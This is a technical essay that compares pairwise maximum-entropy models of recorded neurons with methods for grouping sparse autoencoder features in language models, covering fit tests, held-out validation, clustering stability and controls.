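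The effect is strongest for sparse units. To measure how well single inputs can imitate a product of two inputs, Safaai and Sabatini subtract each input's mean and calculate the covariance between the product and input i alone:

(1 − 2p_i) × Cov(x_i, x_j)

Here p_i is the fraction of tokens on which input i is on. The result is zero when the input is on for half the tokens. When it is on for one token in 512, nearly all of the covariance between the inputs carries over.

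They then took 776 small tables from the hippocampal recording, each giving one neuron's firing probability for all eight states of three inputs. In 674 of them, a model without interactions explained at least half the available information. After they weighted the eight states equally, the model explained less than half in 324 of those 674 tables (48%). They had chosen the tables because the problem was likely in them, so the 48% is not an estimate for neurons in general. In simulated neurons with no interactions, the same procedure gave no false alarms in 13,480 tables.

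I think the objection is right about mechanisms but matters less for grouping. When pairwise couplings approximate a three-unit rule, they still reveal the units involved as a group. However, the coupling sizes are then a poor guide to how the units depend on each other, and the model may fail on text where the rare combinations become common. Language model researchers can test for this more easily than neuroscientists, because they can write prompts that produce those combinations and check whether the units' contributions to the log-odds are still additive.

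### Adding terms beyond pairs

The simplest extension of the pairwise model adds one energy term, V(K), that depends only on the total number K of active units. *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013) calls the result the K-pairwise model, which is the model already used for the retina's energy landscape. For ten retinal neurons, the pairwise model reproduced how often each number of cells fired together, but for 100 its predictions deviated substantially from the data. The extra term corrects this by matching the whole distribution of K.

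V has N + 1 values, but the fields, the couplings and Z can absorb any parabola, so only N − 2 of them are new. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, that adds less than 0.01% to the number of parameters. The term is also easy to include in pseudo-likelihood. If m other units are on, unit i's log-odds become

2H_i − V(m + 1) + V(m)

For SAE features, this would account for some tokens turning on more features of every kind, an effect that a plain pairwise model has to fit through its couplings. It could also enforce a TopK SAE's rule that exactly k features are active, without using the couplings.

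The drawback is that V depends only on how many units are on, not on which ones. It lets the model represent the three-unit parity and common-cause examples exactly, but only because those examples contain no other units. Among thousands of features, a rule about three particular ones has almost no effect on the total number that are on.

Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2012), in *The simplest maximum entropy model for collective behavior in a neural network*, matched only the distribution of K. V(K) can then be computed directly, without a search. Apart from a constant, it is the logarithm of the number of patterns with K units on, minus the logarithm of the measured probability of K. All patterns with the same K are equally likely, so the model contains no information about groups. It could serve as a baseline for measuring how much of the structure comes from the overall activity level alone.

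Triplet terms identify particular units, but a dictionary of 32,768 features has about 5.9 trillion triplets, which is far too many. Three unrelated features that are each on for one token in 512 should fire together about once in 134 million tokens, so reaching 30 expected coincidences would take about 4 billion independent tokens. Groups whose features fire together much more often than chance need less data.

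A realistic approach is to fit the pairs first and then test triplets only within the groups found, since a group of seven features has only 35 triplets. Each triplet term would have to improve predictions on held-out activations, because even a small search will find some triplets that occur by chance. This approach could refine a common-cause group, but it would never find perfect parity, because the units involved have no pairwise couplings and the first step would not group them.

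Hidden units address the common-cause problem directly. The model includes extra on/off units that stand for causes missing from the data, and fitting estimates their couplings to the observed features. In 0/1 coding, one hidden unit with field a and couplings w_i adds the energy term

−ln[1 + exp(a + Σ w_i x_i)]

This single term creates interactions of every order among the features it is coupled to. For 20 features that share one topic, a model with one hidden unit has 41 parameters: 20 couplings, 20 feature fields and one for the hidden unit itself. The pairwise model has 210 and is still only approximate. For the whole dictionary, a hundred hidden units would need about 3.3 million couplings, compared with 537 million in the pairwise model. The features with the largest couplings to a hidden unit also form a candidate group, and a feature can belong to several groups.

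Hidden units make the model harder to fit. The likelihood can have many peaks, so different starting points may lead to different groups. Researchers also have to choose the number of hidden units. The likelihood still involves Z, and ordinary pseudo-likelihood no longer reduces to a set of logistic regressions, because the log-odds of each feature are no longer a weighted sum of the other features' states. A hidden unit may also represent something unhelpful, such as document type or position in the text. Finally, two models with different hidden units can assign almost the same probabilities to the observed features.

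## How well pairwise models describe recorded neurons

Pairwise models fail on some easily constructed examples, but only data can show how often real units behave that way. Neuroscientists began measuring this in 2006. In early recordings, pairwise models described groups of ten cells almost perfectly. They did less well on the larger groups recorded later, and the early successes turned out to be weaker evidence than they first seemed.

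### Ten cells at a time

Schneidman and colleagues showed films of natural scenes to a salamander retina and recorded 40 of its ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. They divided about an hour of activity into 20-millisecond bins and counted a cell as on if it fired at least once in a bin. Correlations between cells were mostly weak, with 90% between −0.02 and 0.1, although a few reached 0.5. For most pairs, assuming that the cells fired independently gave the rate of joint firing to within a few percent.

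The same independence assumption failed for the whole population. Ten cells fired in the same bin several times a minute, while independent cells would do so about once every three weeks, a rate about 100,000 times lower. The assumption underpredicted some individual patterns and overpredicted others. In one group of ten cells, a pattern with five cells on appeared once a minute instead of the predicted once in three years. A pattern with two cells on appeared only three times in an hour instead of every three seconds.

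Schneidman and colleagues fitted pairwise models to 250 groups of ten cells to test whether many weak pairwise correlations were adding up or the cells had higher-order interactions. The models predicted the rates of common patterns to within 10%. On average, pairwise correlations accounted for about 90% of the multi-information, which measures dependence of all orders among the cells. Distinguishing a fitted model from the data would typically take thousands of independent samples, about a hundred times as many as for a model that treats the cells as independent. Results were similar in guinea pig retinas, and in cultured cortical neurons pairwise correlations accounted for over 95% of the multi-information.

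The film was an obvious common cause of the cells' firing, so the researchers also tested a model in which each cell's firing rate followed the film but the cells were otherwise independent. This model had about 10,000 parameters, compared with 55 for the pairwise model, but it explained less of the multi-information in 232 of the 250 groups. A similar comparison would be useful for SAE features, using a model in which each feature's firing rate depends on the topic of the text but the features are otherwise independent.

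### The extrapolation to 200 cells

In these recordings, Schneidman and colleagues measured groups of up to 15 cells and found that multi-information grew roughly as N², like the number of pairs, while the entropy of independent cells grew as N. When extrapolated, the two curves meet at about 200 cells, where the true entropy would be zero and the population would always produce the same pattern.

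The researchers knew this doesn't happen, since all the cells kept changing state. They took 200 cells as the size at which a network must be strongly ordered, and noted that the most strongly correlated patch of retina contains about 175 ganglion cells. In a strongly ordered network, most of a cell's activity would be predictable from the other cells, which could help the brain correct errors.

But the extrapolation breaks down well before 200 cells. If the independent entropy is aN and the multi-information is aN²/200, the true entropy is

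a(N − N²/200)

which peaks at 100 cells and then falls. Recording one more cell can't reduce the entropy of the cells already recorded, so growth as N² has to stop. Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2009), in *Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems*, made this objection. They expect entropy to grow in proportion to N in large populations, because each cell has some noise that the others can't predict.

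### Why small groups look pairwise

Their more serious objection is that a pairwise model will fit a small enough group of rarely active units almost regardless of how the units interact. They measure the quality of the fit with an error ratio:

Δ = (divergence of the pairwise model from the data) / (divergence of the independent model from the data)

This is one minus the pairwise share, so a share of 90% means Δ = 0.1.

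Let r be the average probability that a unit is on, so Nr is the average number of units on at once. When Nr is far below 1, most samples have at most one unit on. Both models match the firing rates, so both describe these samples well.

The independent model's first errors come from pairs of units that fire together. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the probability that a given pair fires together is proportional to r². The pairwise model matches those probabilities, so its first errors come from triples. There are N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 of them, each with a probability proportional to r³. Dividing one error by the other gives

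Δ ≈ g(N − 2)r

The factor g doesn't depend on N or r. It depends on how much more or less often than chance pairs and triples fire together. If all units have the same firing rate, the contributions to the two divergences, in natural-log units, are

each pair: r²(c ln c − c + 1)

each triple: r³(t ln(t/m) − t + m)

Here c is the rate at which the pair fires together divided by the rate expected by chance, t is the same ratio for the triple, and m is the pairwise model's prediction of t.

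Roudi and colleagues conclude that Δ starts small and grows linearly with N for any true distribution. A small or linearly growing Δ is therefore no evidence about large populations. They put the crossover at

N = 1/r

and recommend testing groups well above this size. Even there, a good fit may not extend to the whole population, but at least it is no longer close to automatic.

The ten retinal cells had an Nr of about 0.35, which puts the crossover near 29 cells. The 90% share was therefore weak evidence about the 200-cell patch, although it correctly described the groups of ten. In two other studies, of cortical neurons, Nr was between 0.06 and 0.4.

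Roudi and colleagues checked the formula by simulating networks with random three-unit interactions. At r = 0.024, the formula matched the actual errors almost perfectly for groups of up to ten units. At r = 0.037, it was inaccurate at every size. The formula can also fail at low firing rates if some units fire together far more often than chance, as related SAE features often do.

The same calculation shows that, below the crossover, a coupling in 0/1 coding stays close to ln c, its value for an isolated pair of rare units, even when the model includes other units. Plotting the fitted couplings against ln c is therefore an easy way to check whether the fit adds information beyond ln c. Schneidman and colleagues had found no simple relation between coupling and correlation, but they used the ordinary correlation coefficient, which also depends on the firing rates.

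The coding of the states also explains why their fields were weaker in larger groups. They used +1/−1 coding, in which each field includes a quarter of the sum of the unit's 0/1 couplings, so adding units changes the fields even when the 0/1 fields and couplings stay the same.

Neuroscientists can also improve the fit just by using shorter time bins, because this lowers r. But neighbouring bins then depend on each other more strongly, and the model does not include this dependence.

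### The crossover for sparse features

In the Llama dictionary that Bhalla and colleagues used, a typical feature is active on one token in 512, so the crossover is near 512 features. Ten typical features have an Nr of 0.02, about an eighteenth of the value for the ten retinal cells. A good fit to ten such features is therefore very weak evidence that the model would fit the whole dictionary, for which Nr is 64.

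Suppose two-thirds of the text is in English and ten features fire only there, independently of each other. Each pair then fires together 1.5 times as often as expected by chance, and each triple 2.25 times as often. The pairwise model predicts about 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 for the triples, which is 50% too high. Its pairwise share is still about 99% because triples are rare. The model therefore appears to fit very well, even though the features don't interact and their correlations come from a single hidden variable, the language of the text.

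The crossover also depends on choices unrelated to the language model. Doubling the dictionary while keeping 64 features on would raise it to 1,024 features, making a test on ten features even easier to pass. Recording whether a feature fires anywhere in a block of 256 tokens would lower it. If its activations were spread evenly, a typical feature would be on in 39% of blocks, and the crossover would be between two and three features.

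Features chosen for a topic fire more often on text about that topic. If ten temperature features were each on for a fifth of the tokens in weather reports, the crossover would be five features, so a good fit to all ten would be informative, but only about weather reports. Roudi and colleagues also assume that the units are a random sample of the population, so results from a hand-picked group don't extend to the rest of the dictionary.

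Even a low Nr doesn't guarantee a good fit when features are strongly related. Suppose code makes up a seventh of the text, and ten features fire only in code. Within code they fire independently of each other, and each is on for one token in 512 overall. Each pair then fires together seven times as often as chance. The pairwise share is only about 75%. The model predicts that all ten features are on together for about one token in 85,000, which accounts for nearly half of the joint firings it predicts, but in reality this would essentially never happen.

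This is a small version of the false second peak in the hippocampus model. *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* (Rostami, Porta Mana and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem in a pairwise model applied to neural recordings. For some population sizes, the second peak corresponded to 90% of the neurons firing within a few milliseconds. With ten features, the error is easy to detect because a million samples from the model should contain about 12 with every feature on, whereas a million real tokens should contain none.

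Small groups can be informative about large ones if units have direct couplings only with their neighbours. Roudi and colleagues show that the relevant quantity is then the number of neighbours times r, which doesn't grow with the population. They suggest that a study of primate retina by Jonathon Shlens and colleagues may have benefited from this, because couplings between adjacent cells were enough to fit its data. If each SAE feature had direct couplings with only ten others, a good fit to small groups could carry over to the whole dictionary. Features for broad topics make this less likely because they have many neighbours.

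### Larger groups in the retina

By 2014, researchers could test pairwise models on groups larger than the crossover size. Tkačik and colleagues studied collective states in groups of up to 120 retinal cells and found that pairwise interactions alone were not enough to describe groups of 40 or more.

The pairwise model failed most clearly in predicting the distribution of the number of cells firing at once. With 40 cells, it missed the tail of this distribution, where unusually many cells fire together. With 100 cells, its probability of complete silence was off by nearly a factor of three. These errors were far larger than the measurement error, though much smaller than those of the independent model, whose probability of silence was off by a factor of about 20.

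The researchers also examined connected triplet correlations, which measure how three cells vary together after subtracting each cell's average. Triplets with stronger correlations in the data also tended to have stronger predicted correlations, but the pairwise model overestimated the positive values and failed to predict the clearly negative ones.

The K-pairwise model adds an energy term for the total number of active cells. Adding this term cut the average triplet error roughly in half, which is surprising because the term ignores which cells are active and accounted for only about 5% of the variation in energy between patterns. The pairwise couplings stayed roughly the same.

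The plain pairwise model mispredicted overall activity, but adding a term to correct this didn't substantially change which cells appeared to be linked. That stability may matter most for finding groups. It may not hold for SAE features, which are much sparser, but researchers could easily check by fitting the couplings with and without the extra term.

Tkačik and colleagues also tested whether their models were fitting noise. They fitted the models to 90% of the film's repeats, then compared the probability the models assigned to those repeats with the probability they assigned to the remaining 10%. The two agreed for groups of up to 120 cells. This rules out serious overfitting, but it doesn't show that the models would work for a different film, since both sets of repeats came from the same 19-second film.

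The average triplet error didn't grow with the size of the group, even though the number of triplets grew much faster than the number of parameters. One explanation the researchers suggest is that larger groups leave out fewer of the cells that influence the recorded ones, so missing cells cause fewer higher-order interactions.

### Large populations in the cortex

The results were less encouraging in the cortex. In *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*, Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024) analysed neurons from the visual, auditory, motor and somatosensory cortices of rats looking for food. Their main dataset contained about two hours of activity from 495 visual and auditory neurons, divided into 20-millisecond bins. They drew 100 random groups of each size up to 100 neurons.

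The pairwise share was close to 100% for groups of fewer than ten neurons, averaged about 80% for groups of 10 to 15, and fell to about 20% at 40 neurons, where it levelled off. The neurons fired roughly five or six times a second, which put the crossover at only eight to ten neurons. The fit therefore got worse at about the size where the theory stops guaranteeing a good one. The results were similar with exact Boltzmann learning instead of pseudo-likelihood, and when each cortical area was analysed separately.

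The table compares these groups with SAE features. The values of Nr for the cortex are approximate.

| Units | Average number on at once (Nr) | Pairwise share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 retinal cells | 0.35 | about 90% |
| 10 to 15 cortical neurons | 1.2 to 1.8 | about 80% |
| 40 cortical neurons | 5 | about 20% |
| 10 typical SAE features | 0.02 | near 100% expected if weakly related |
| Full dictionary of 32,768 features | 64 | not known |

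The 20% share may be too low. Olsen and colleagues estimated the entropy of the data by using the observed frequency of each pattern as its true probability. With about 450,000 samples, this can't give an entropy above 18.8 bits, however many neurons the group contains. The estimated entropy levelled off at about 40 neurons, although the true entropy should keep growing. An underestimate adds the same amount to the errors of both models, which lowers the pairwise share. Olsen and colleagues report that limited data didn't substantially affect their results, and their method of estimating Z slightly favoured the pairwise model. Even so, the decline in groups of up to 20 neurons, for which they could calculate Z exactly, is more reliable than the final value.

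A low pairwise share can also occur when both models are good. In one group of 15 neurons with 10-millisecond bins, the pairwise share was 61%, but the independent model's divergence was only 0.0175, in natural-log units. The pairwise model reduced this to 0.0068, and adding triplet terms reduced it only to 0.0063. With 80-millisecond bins, the share was similar, at 50%, but the divergence was 0.308 for the independent model and 0.155 for the pairwise model, and triplet terms reduced it to 0.117. Higher-order terms were worth adding only with the longer bins. The share could be misleading in the same way for sparse features, so researchers should report the divergences as well.

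The pairwise model did better on other measures. In large groups, it still predicted the number of neurons firing at once and the average product of three neurons' states fairly well. But the average product depends heavily on firing rates, and in the examples that Olsen and colleagues show, the independent model predicted it well too. Both models predicted connected triplet correlations poorly, even for ten neurons. Predicting the average product well is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured how three units depend on each other.

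In the visual cortex, the fit also depended on sensory input. The pairwise share was lower in the dark, mainly because the neurons fired more independently. In the auditory cortex, playing white noise made no clear difference. In a language model, the pairwise share might similarly differ between, say, code and fiction, in which case a single figure for mixed text could hide a poor fit to one of them.

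Despite the low share, the couplings were informative. They were stronger on average between neurons in the same cortical area than between visual and auditory neurons, although the model was fitted without information about the areas. Olsen and colleagues also tracked the strongest couplings from groups of 20 neurons as they added more neurons, and the order of these couplings stayed largely the same. This is encouraging for grouping features, because the couplings could reveal which units belong together even when the model gave inaccurate probabilities for whole patterns.

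Olsen and colleagues also asked whether large models enter a regime with so many separate stable states that sampling becomes very difficult. They used a stricter test than looking for patterns that are stable against single flips. Models with more neurons came closer to this regime, but even those with 490 hadn't reached it. Linear extrapolation puts the boundary between about 2,500 and 6,000 neurons. A full SAE dictionary is much larger, but its features are far sparser, so its boundary could be at a very different size.

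The retinal study had found rapidly growing numbers of single-flip minima in much smaller groups, and its researchers saw them as a possible basis for error correction. Olsen and colleagues suggest that the landscape may become more rugged because a pairwise model needs many stable states to match many conflicting correlations. In that case, the states would be artifacts of the model rather than properties of the brain.

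### Comparison with random models

The maximum-entropy model is one of many distributions that match the same firing rates and pair rates. In *Random versus maximum entropy models of neural population activity*, Ferrari, Obuchi and Mora (2017) tested whether it was a better choice than the others. Using the 2006 retinal recordings, they drew distributions at random from all those that matched the firing rates and pair rates of a group of cells. For eight cells, these distributions can vary in 219 independent ways.

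In groups of seven cells, the maximum-entropy model performed better than nearly all the random distributions. Averaging those distributions improved their performance, and in smaller groups the average sometimes outperformed the maximum-entropy model. In groups of eight, the maximum-entropy model outperformed the average in all 200 cases. Where the maximum-entropy model did worse, the cells tended to be strongly correlated, and the model overestimated how often three of them fired together.

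This is useful evidence that maximizing entropy is better than choosing arbitrarily, but the random models are a weak baseline when cells rarely fire. Suppose three independent cells are each on in 2% of bins. Each pair is on together in 0.04% of bins, and given only these pair rates, the triple rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.04%. The average random model predicts the midpoint, 0.02%, which is 25 times the true rate of 0.0008%. For three independent SAE features that are each on for one token in 512, the same model would overestimate the triple rate by a factor of 256.

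Groups of eight retinal cells are also smaller than the crossover size, below which a pairwise maximum-entropy model should do well anyway. Comparing the pairwise model with one based on topics or hidden units would be a harder test and more relevant to SAE features.

### What a good fit says about the mechanism

Roudi and colleagues' argument implies that a pairwise model's success with a small group of rarely active units is weak evidence about how the network is organized. Merchan and Nemenman reach a similar conclusion about systems with strong interactions, including some whose units are active much more often than those Roudi and colleagues consider. Researchers sometimes do treat a pairwise model's success as evidence of this kind. *Cell Density Impacts Population Activity in Human iPSC-Derived Neural Networks*, a study of neurons grown from stem cells, describes the intuition that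 a pairwise model's predictive power reflects the complexity of the network's organization.

In their simulated networks, all the interactions involved three or four units, but dense, strong interactions often made the units form clusters that changed state together. One network of 21 units with only four-unit interactions split into two clusters, in each of which one unit's state almost determined all the others. A pairwise model can describe this by linking every unit to one unit in its cluster, and the model's divergence from the true distribution was only 0.00008 bits per unit. The divergence was 0.032 bits per unit in another network, whose four clusters were less distinct, and 0.16 bits per unit in a third, which had many small, blurred clusters.

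The pair terms come from averaging the four-unit interactions. Each interaction that involves units i and j has the form K s_i s_j s_k s_l. Adding these up gives s_i s_j times a sum over the other units. If that sum is roughly the same across the likely patterns, it acts like an ordinary coupling between i and j, although the network has no such coupling.

Merchan and Nemenman say it is unclear whether this explains the results from real neurons. The cells in the 2006 experiment had much lower entropy than the simulated units, and their correlations rarely exceeded 0.2. The low firing rates that Roudi and colleagues emphasize seem a better explanation for those cells. But the simulations show that low firing rates aren't the only reason a pairwise model can fit a network that has no pairwise interactions.

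The units in each cluster changed state together, so the clusters were real groups. Several near-copies of one SAE feature could form a similar cluster. Strong couplings would show that the features belong together, but not whether they share one direction in activation space or depend on a more complicated combination of inputs.

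## Testing feature groups on new activations and by intervention

After finding a group of strongly coupled features, researchers still need to test whether the fitted model predicts on/off patterns in new text, whether the same group appears when they repeat the analysis, and whether its features act together on the language model's output. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the others. For example, a group can appear every time because its features all fire on program code, even if the network never combines them.

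Answering the first two questions requires held-out activations, from inputs that were not used to fit the model or form the groups. The held-out inputs should be whole documents, because neighbouring tokens share much of the same information.

### Predicting new patterns

The most complete test is the held-out log-likelihood, the average of log₂ P(s) over the activation patterns s in held-out text. A model of rarely active features scores well just by predicting that they are off, so the useful number is the gain over a model with the same firing rates and no couplings.

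On the text used to fit it, the pairwise model of features A and B gains 0.15 bits per token over the independent model. Suppose that in new documents each feature is still on for 20 tokens in 100, but they fire together on 8 instead of 12. That is still twice the rate expected by chance, but the gain falls to 0.002 bits because the fitted coupling is now too strong. With 7 joint firings, the pairwise model would do worse than the independent one. A held-out score tests the sizes of the couplings as well as the choice of pairs, so a poor score doesn't prove that the groups are wrong.

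Calculating the log-likelihood requires Z. For up to 100 neurons, Olsen and colleagues estimated it from the identity Z = exp(−E(s)) / P(s), which holds for every pattern s. Replacing P(s) with the measured frequency of one common pattern, such as silence, gives a rough estimate. They combined all the observed patterns, giving more weight to the probable ones, and got closer to the exact Z in groups of 25 neurons. The method needs patterns that recur, but hardly any will when 64 of 32,768 features are on at a time.

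Testing groups is easier than testing the full model. Refitting the model with couplings only inside each group makes the groups independent, so Z becomes a product of small sums. Dividing 32,768 features into groups of seven takes about 600,000 terms in total, fewer than an exact fit of 20 units. Researchers could then exactly compare the held-out gain of the Louvain groups with that of groups from a simpler measure, or of random groups with the same sizes and similar firing rates. The gain would mostly reflect joint firing, because mutual exclusion between rare features carries little information. Seven features that are each on for one token in 512 and never overlap would add only about 0.0001 bits per token.

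Held-out pseudo-likelihood can be computed without Z, even for the full model, but it counts shared information more than once. For A and B the gain is 0.31 bits, because each feature helps to predict the other. If three features are each on half the time and always match, the gain is 3 bits, although the dependence among them is only 2 bits. A dictionary full of near-copies of the same features would therefore score very well.

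The model's probability that one unit is on, given the states of all the others, can be checked for calibration. Tkačik and colleagues did this with a model of 120 retinal cells that included the extra term for total activity. They collected all the moments when the model gave a cell roughly the same value of H_i and checked how often the cell fired. The measured rates followed the predicted curve wherever data were plentiful. A plain pairwise model of the three topic features from the common-cause example would fail this test because it overestimates how often a feature is on when the other two are.

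### Triplets and total activity

Statistics that the fit didn't use can show where a model goes wrong. One is the connected triplet correlation:

c_ijk = average of (s_i − m_i)(s_j − m_j)(s_k − m_k)

Olsen and colleagues turn it into a score by summing squared errors over all triplets:

score = 1 − Σ(data − pairwise)² / Σ(data − independent)²

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than assuming independence. For the three topic features the score is 0.60, even though pairs account for 93% of the multi-information. Using the plain average of s_i s_j s_k instead raises the score to 0.93, because that average includes the pair rates, which the model matches by construction.

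In the cortical recordings, scores of this kind varied more across groups of neurons than divergence-based scores did, so I would report them only alongside a likelihood.

Measured triplets are noisy as well, so Tkačik and colleagues compared their models' errors with the difference between two halves of the recording, which shows roughly how well any model could do. With the total-activity term, the error was slightly above that level.

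Most triplets of SAE features fire together too rarely to measure, so the check is practical only inside groups, where it can be enough to reject a pairwise model. For example, the pairwise model of the three circle features would fail the check because it predicts that all three are sometimes on together, when they never are.

Another check compares the measured distribution of the number of active units with the model's. Olsen and colleagues score the match with the same kind of ratio, but a score based on squared errors can miss a serious fault. If the model's distribution has a false peak where all 100 neurons fire together in one moment out of 400, that peak adds only about 0.000006 to the sum of squares. Plotting the two distributions on a logarithmic scale would reveal it.

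The samples can also miss the high-activity peak, and Rostami and colleagues warn that this disrupts Boltzmann learning too. A bad model may then pass a check that starts every simulation with all units off. Starting some simulations with most units on is a simple precaution.

Passing these tests on ten typical features would be weak evidence for a pairwise model, as it is with neurons, because such a model closely fits almost any distribution of so few rarely active units.

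### Refitting on separate documents

To see whether groups recur, researchers can split the documents into halves, run the whole pipeline on each and compare the results. Both runs use the same dictionary, so each feature has a group in both. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures the agreement by counting pairs of features:

ARI = (n_both − n_chance) / (½(n₁ + n₂) − n_chance)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs that fall in the same group in the first and second runs, and n_both is the number that do so in both. The chance value n_chance is n₁n₂ divided by the total number of pairs. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

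Suppose the first run divides eight features into 1–4 and 5–8, and the second run moves feature 4 into the other group. The first run puts 6 + 6 = 12 pairs together, the second 3 + 10 = 13, and 9 pairs are together in both. With 28 pairs in all, n_chance is 12 × 13 / 28 = 5.6, so

ARI = (9 − 5.6) / (12.5 − 5.6) = 0.49

The unadjusted Rand index is the share of pairs that are together in both runs or apart in both, here 21 of 28, or 0.75. It is useless for a large dictionary because almost every pair is apart in both runs. Two unrelated ways of dividing 32,768 features into groups of seven agree on 99.96% of pairs.

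Large groups dominate the ARI. A single group of 700 features contains as many pairs as 11,650 groups of seven, which is more groups than the dictionary has room for. One large, stable group of common features could therefore keep the ARI high even if all the small groups had changed. Reporting the best match for each group separately avoids this problem.

Comparing models fitted to random halves of the same corpus tests only for sampling error. Comparing a model fitted to code with one fitted to fiction is a harder test, but a low score isn't necessarily a failure, because couplings describe features in a particular body of text. It also helps to run Louvain several times on the same couplings, because its result can depend on the order in which it visits the features.

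### Controls that keep firing rates

A control on data without real correlations shows what the method finds by chance. Tkačik and colleagues shuffled the time bins separately for each neuron, which keeps every firing rate but removes the correlations between neurons. The correlations left by chance had a standard deviation of 0.0018. In the real data, only about 6% of correlations were too small to distinguish from zero.

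SAE features need this control too, but they can pass it just by sharing a topic. In the earlier example, features that fire only in code fire together seven times as often as expected by chance, even though they don't interact. Shuffling across all tokens brings this ratio down to 1. Shuffling only within each document leaves it near 7, so the excess joint firing comes from sharing documents rather than tokens.

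Swapping, unlike either shuffle, preserves the number of active features per token. It selects two tokens and two features where each token has a different one of the two features active, exchanges those features between the tokens, and repeats this many times. This randomizes the combinations while preserving each feature's firing rate. With TopK SAEs, swapping is the only one of these controls that keeps exactly k features active per token.

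Researchers should run every step on the shuffled data, including the choice of penalty and the clustering, since Louvain can divide even a random network into groups. For the PCA check, they should separately compare the groups with random groups of the same size and similar firing rates.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses a different control for single features, comparing SAEs trained on GPT-2 with SAEs trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If the same control were applied to groups, any that also appeared in the random network would reflect the text and the SAE, not anything the language model had learned.

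### Other seeds and dictionaries

Training another SAE changes the features themselves, even when only the random seed differs, so the ARI no longer applies directly. The usual first step is to match features one to one by direction. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) did this for a 15-feature SAE trained five times. On average, 93.3% of the features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The paper contrasts this with the roughly 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported for large SAEs.

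At that rate, an ARI computed on the matched features would leave out most of the dictionary and cover only its most stable features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stable features tend to fire often and have clear meanings, and broader clusters may be more consistent than single features.

Some evidence suggests that sets of features carry over better than single features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on the small model Pythia-70M from different seeds. An attribution graph estimates how much features contribute to each other and to the output. Translating one SAE's graph into another's by matching single features gave a score of 0.22, where 1 is perfect. Representing each feature by a sparse combination of the other SAE's features raised the score to 0.57 on held-out text. Some improvement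 was likely because combinations have more freedom than single matches, but overfitting alone can't explain the held-out score.

A further comparison covered only the part of the graph involving the features that the first SAE had selected. The score was 0.85 when the combinations could use every feature of the second SAE, but 0.47 when they could use only the features the second SAE had selected. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from which features each SAE selects rather than from what its dictionary can represent. This matters for on/off models because those selections are their only data.

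*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that features that rarely reappear from one seed to the next are still concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear, which explains how a group can persist while its individual features change. In a toy model with known structure, SAEs found the right subspace but divided it into different features each time. It therefore makes sense to compare groups between SAEs by the subspaces that their feature directions span, or by how active each group is on the same held-out tokens.

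*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives an example of a well-controlled score, although it concerns groups of vocabulary tokens rather than features. It trained three SAEs with different seeds to explain a language model's token scores, for instance why it prefers "bug" to "insect". For each contrast, it listed the tokens that two of the SAEs agreed on and measured how many of them another SAE trained the same way also found. That SAE found 75%, compared with about 49% for a nearest-neighbour method, and tokens taken from a different contrast matched only 1.4%. The 75% slightly overstates the method's consistency, because the list leaves out tokens on which the first two SAEs disagreed, and the full groups varied between runs.

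### The evidence for the Llama groups

By these standards, the groups that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B have passed few tests.

| Test | What the study reports for Llama |
|---|---|
| Held-out likelihood or pseudo-likelihood of the pairwise model | Nothing |
| Triplets or number of active features | Nothing |
| Refitting on separate documents | Nothing |
| Comparing coupling-based groups between SAEs | Nothing |
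| Shuffled control | Nothing |
| Known concepts | Temperature, colours and political bias form separate groups in one SAE |
| Few dimensions | PCA check for a sharp drop in variance |
| Agreement between SAEs | Close for known concepts, weak for single features |

The study used held-out activations to check how well the SAEs reconstruct them, not to test the pairwise model. For that model, it cites the 2006 retina experiment as showing that pairwise interactions account for the vast majority of correlations among neurons. That result came from groups of ten cells, so it can't replace a test on a dictionary of 32,768 features.

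The best evidence for the groups is that the pipeline recovered three known concepts without access to the labels. The PCA check adds some evidence because it uses activation values, which the on/off model leaves out. Neither result shows that the same groups would form again.

The agreement between SAEs is less relevant than it seems. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs with optimal transport, a method that finds how to turn one set of points into another with the least total movement, and found strong alignment only for activations on inputs from a single known concept. But they also note that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. Two accurate SAEs should therefore agree about temperature prompts even if neither SAE's couplings put the temperature features in the same group.

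The missing tests would be fairly easy to run. Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs on the same layer, so they could run the pipeline on a second one and look for the temperature group there. They also knew which manifolds each point in their artificial data combined, so they could label each feature with the manifold it responds to most and score the groups with an ARI, instead of only comparing pictures of the couplings.

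### Firing together and acting together

Couplings are estimated from observation, so they describe which features are active together in the text, but not what later layers do with them. Two near-copies of a feature have a strong coupling, but if later layers respond in proportion to their shared direction, the effect of removing both is the sum of the effects of removing each. Features for "star" and "coffee" may rarely fire together, but when they do, the combination can mean Starbucks.

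Measuring joint effects requires an intervention. Let g be some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The interaction between features i and j is

Δ_ij = g(both) − g(only i) − g(only j) + g(neither)

where "only i" means that the researchers have removed feature j's contribution. Δ is zero if the effects add up. It is positive if the answer needs both features and negative if either is enough.

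A group of features can affect the output even if the features don't interact. For example, several temperature features might each push the output towards words like "hot", with their effects adding up. A basic test would be to remove the whole group and check whether outputs about temperature change more than other outputs. This result should be compared with the effect of removing other sets of features of the same size, with similar firing rates and similar total contributions.

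Removing features can't test a group whose members exclude each other. If only the Monday feature is on, removing the Tuesday feature changes nothing, so Δ is zero for every pair. Researchers can instead replace the Monday feature's contribution with the Tuesday feature's and check whether the output changes from Monday to Tuesday.

Bhalla and colleagues did something similar with whole activation vectors. They averaged the activations for each range of a known concept, such as temperature, and moved a prompt's activation from one average to the next in small steps. The model's descriptions changed smoothly. This is evidence that the geometry of temperature affects the output. The experiment doesn't test the groups, because the directions came from labelled prompts rather than from the couplings.

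### Measuring interactions among SAE features

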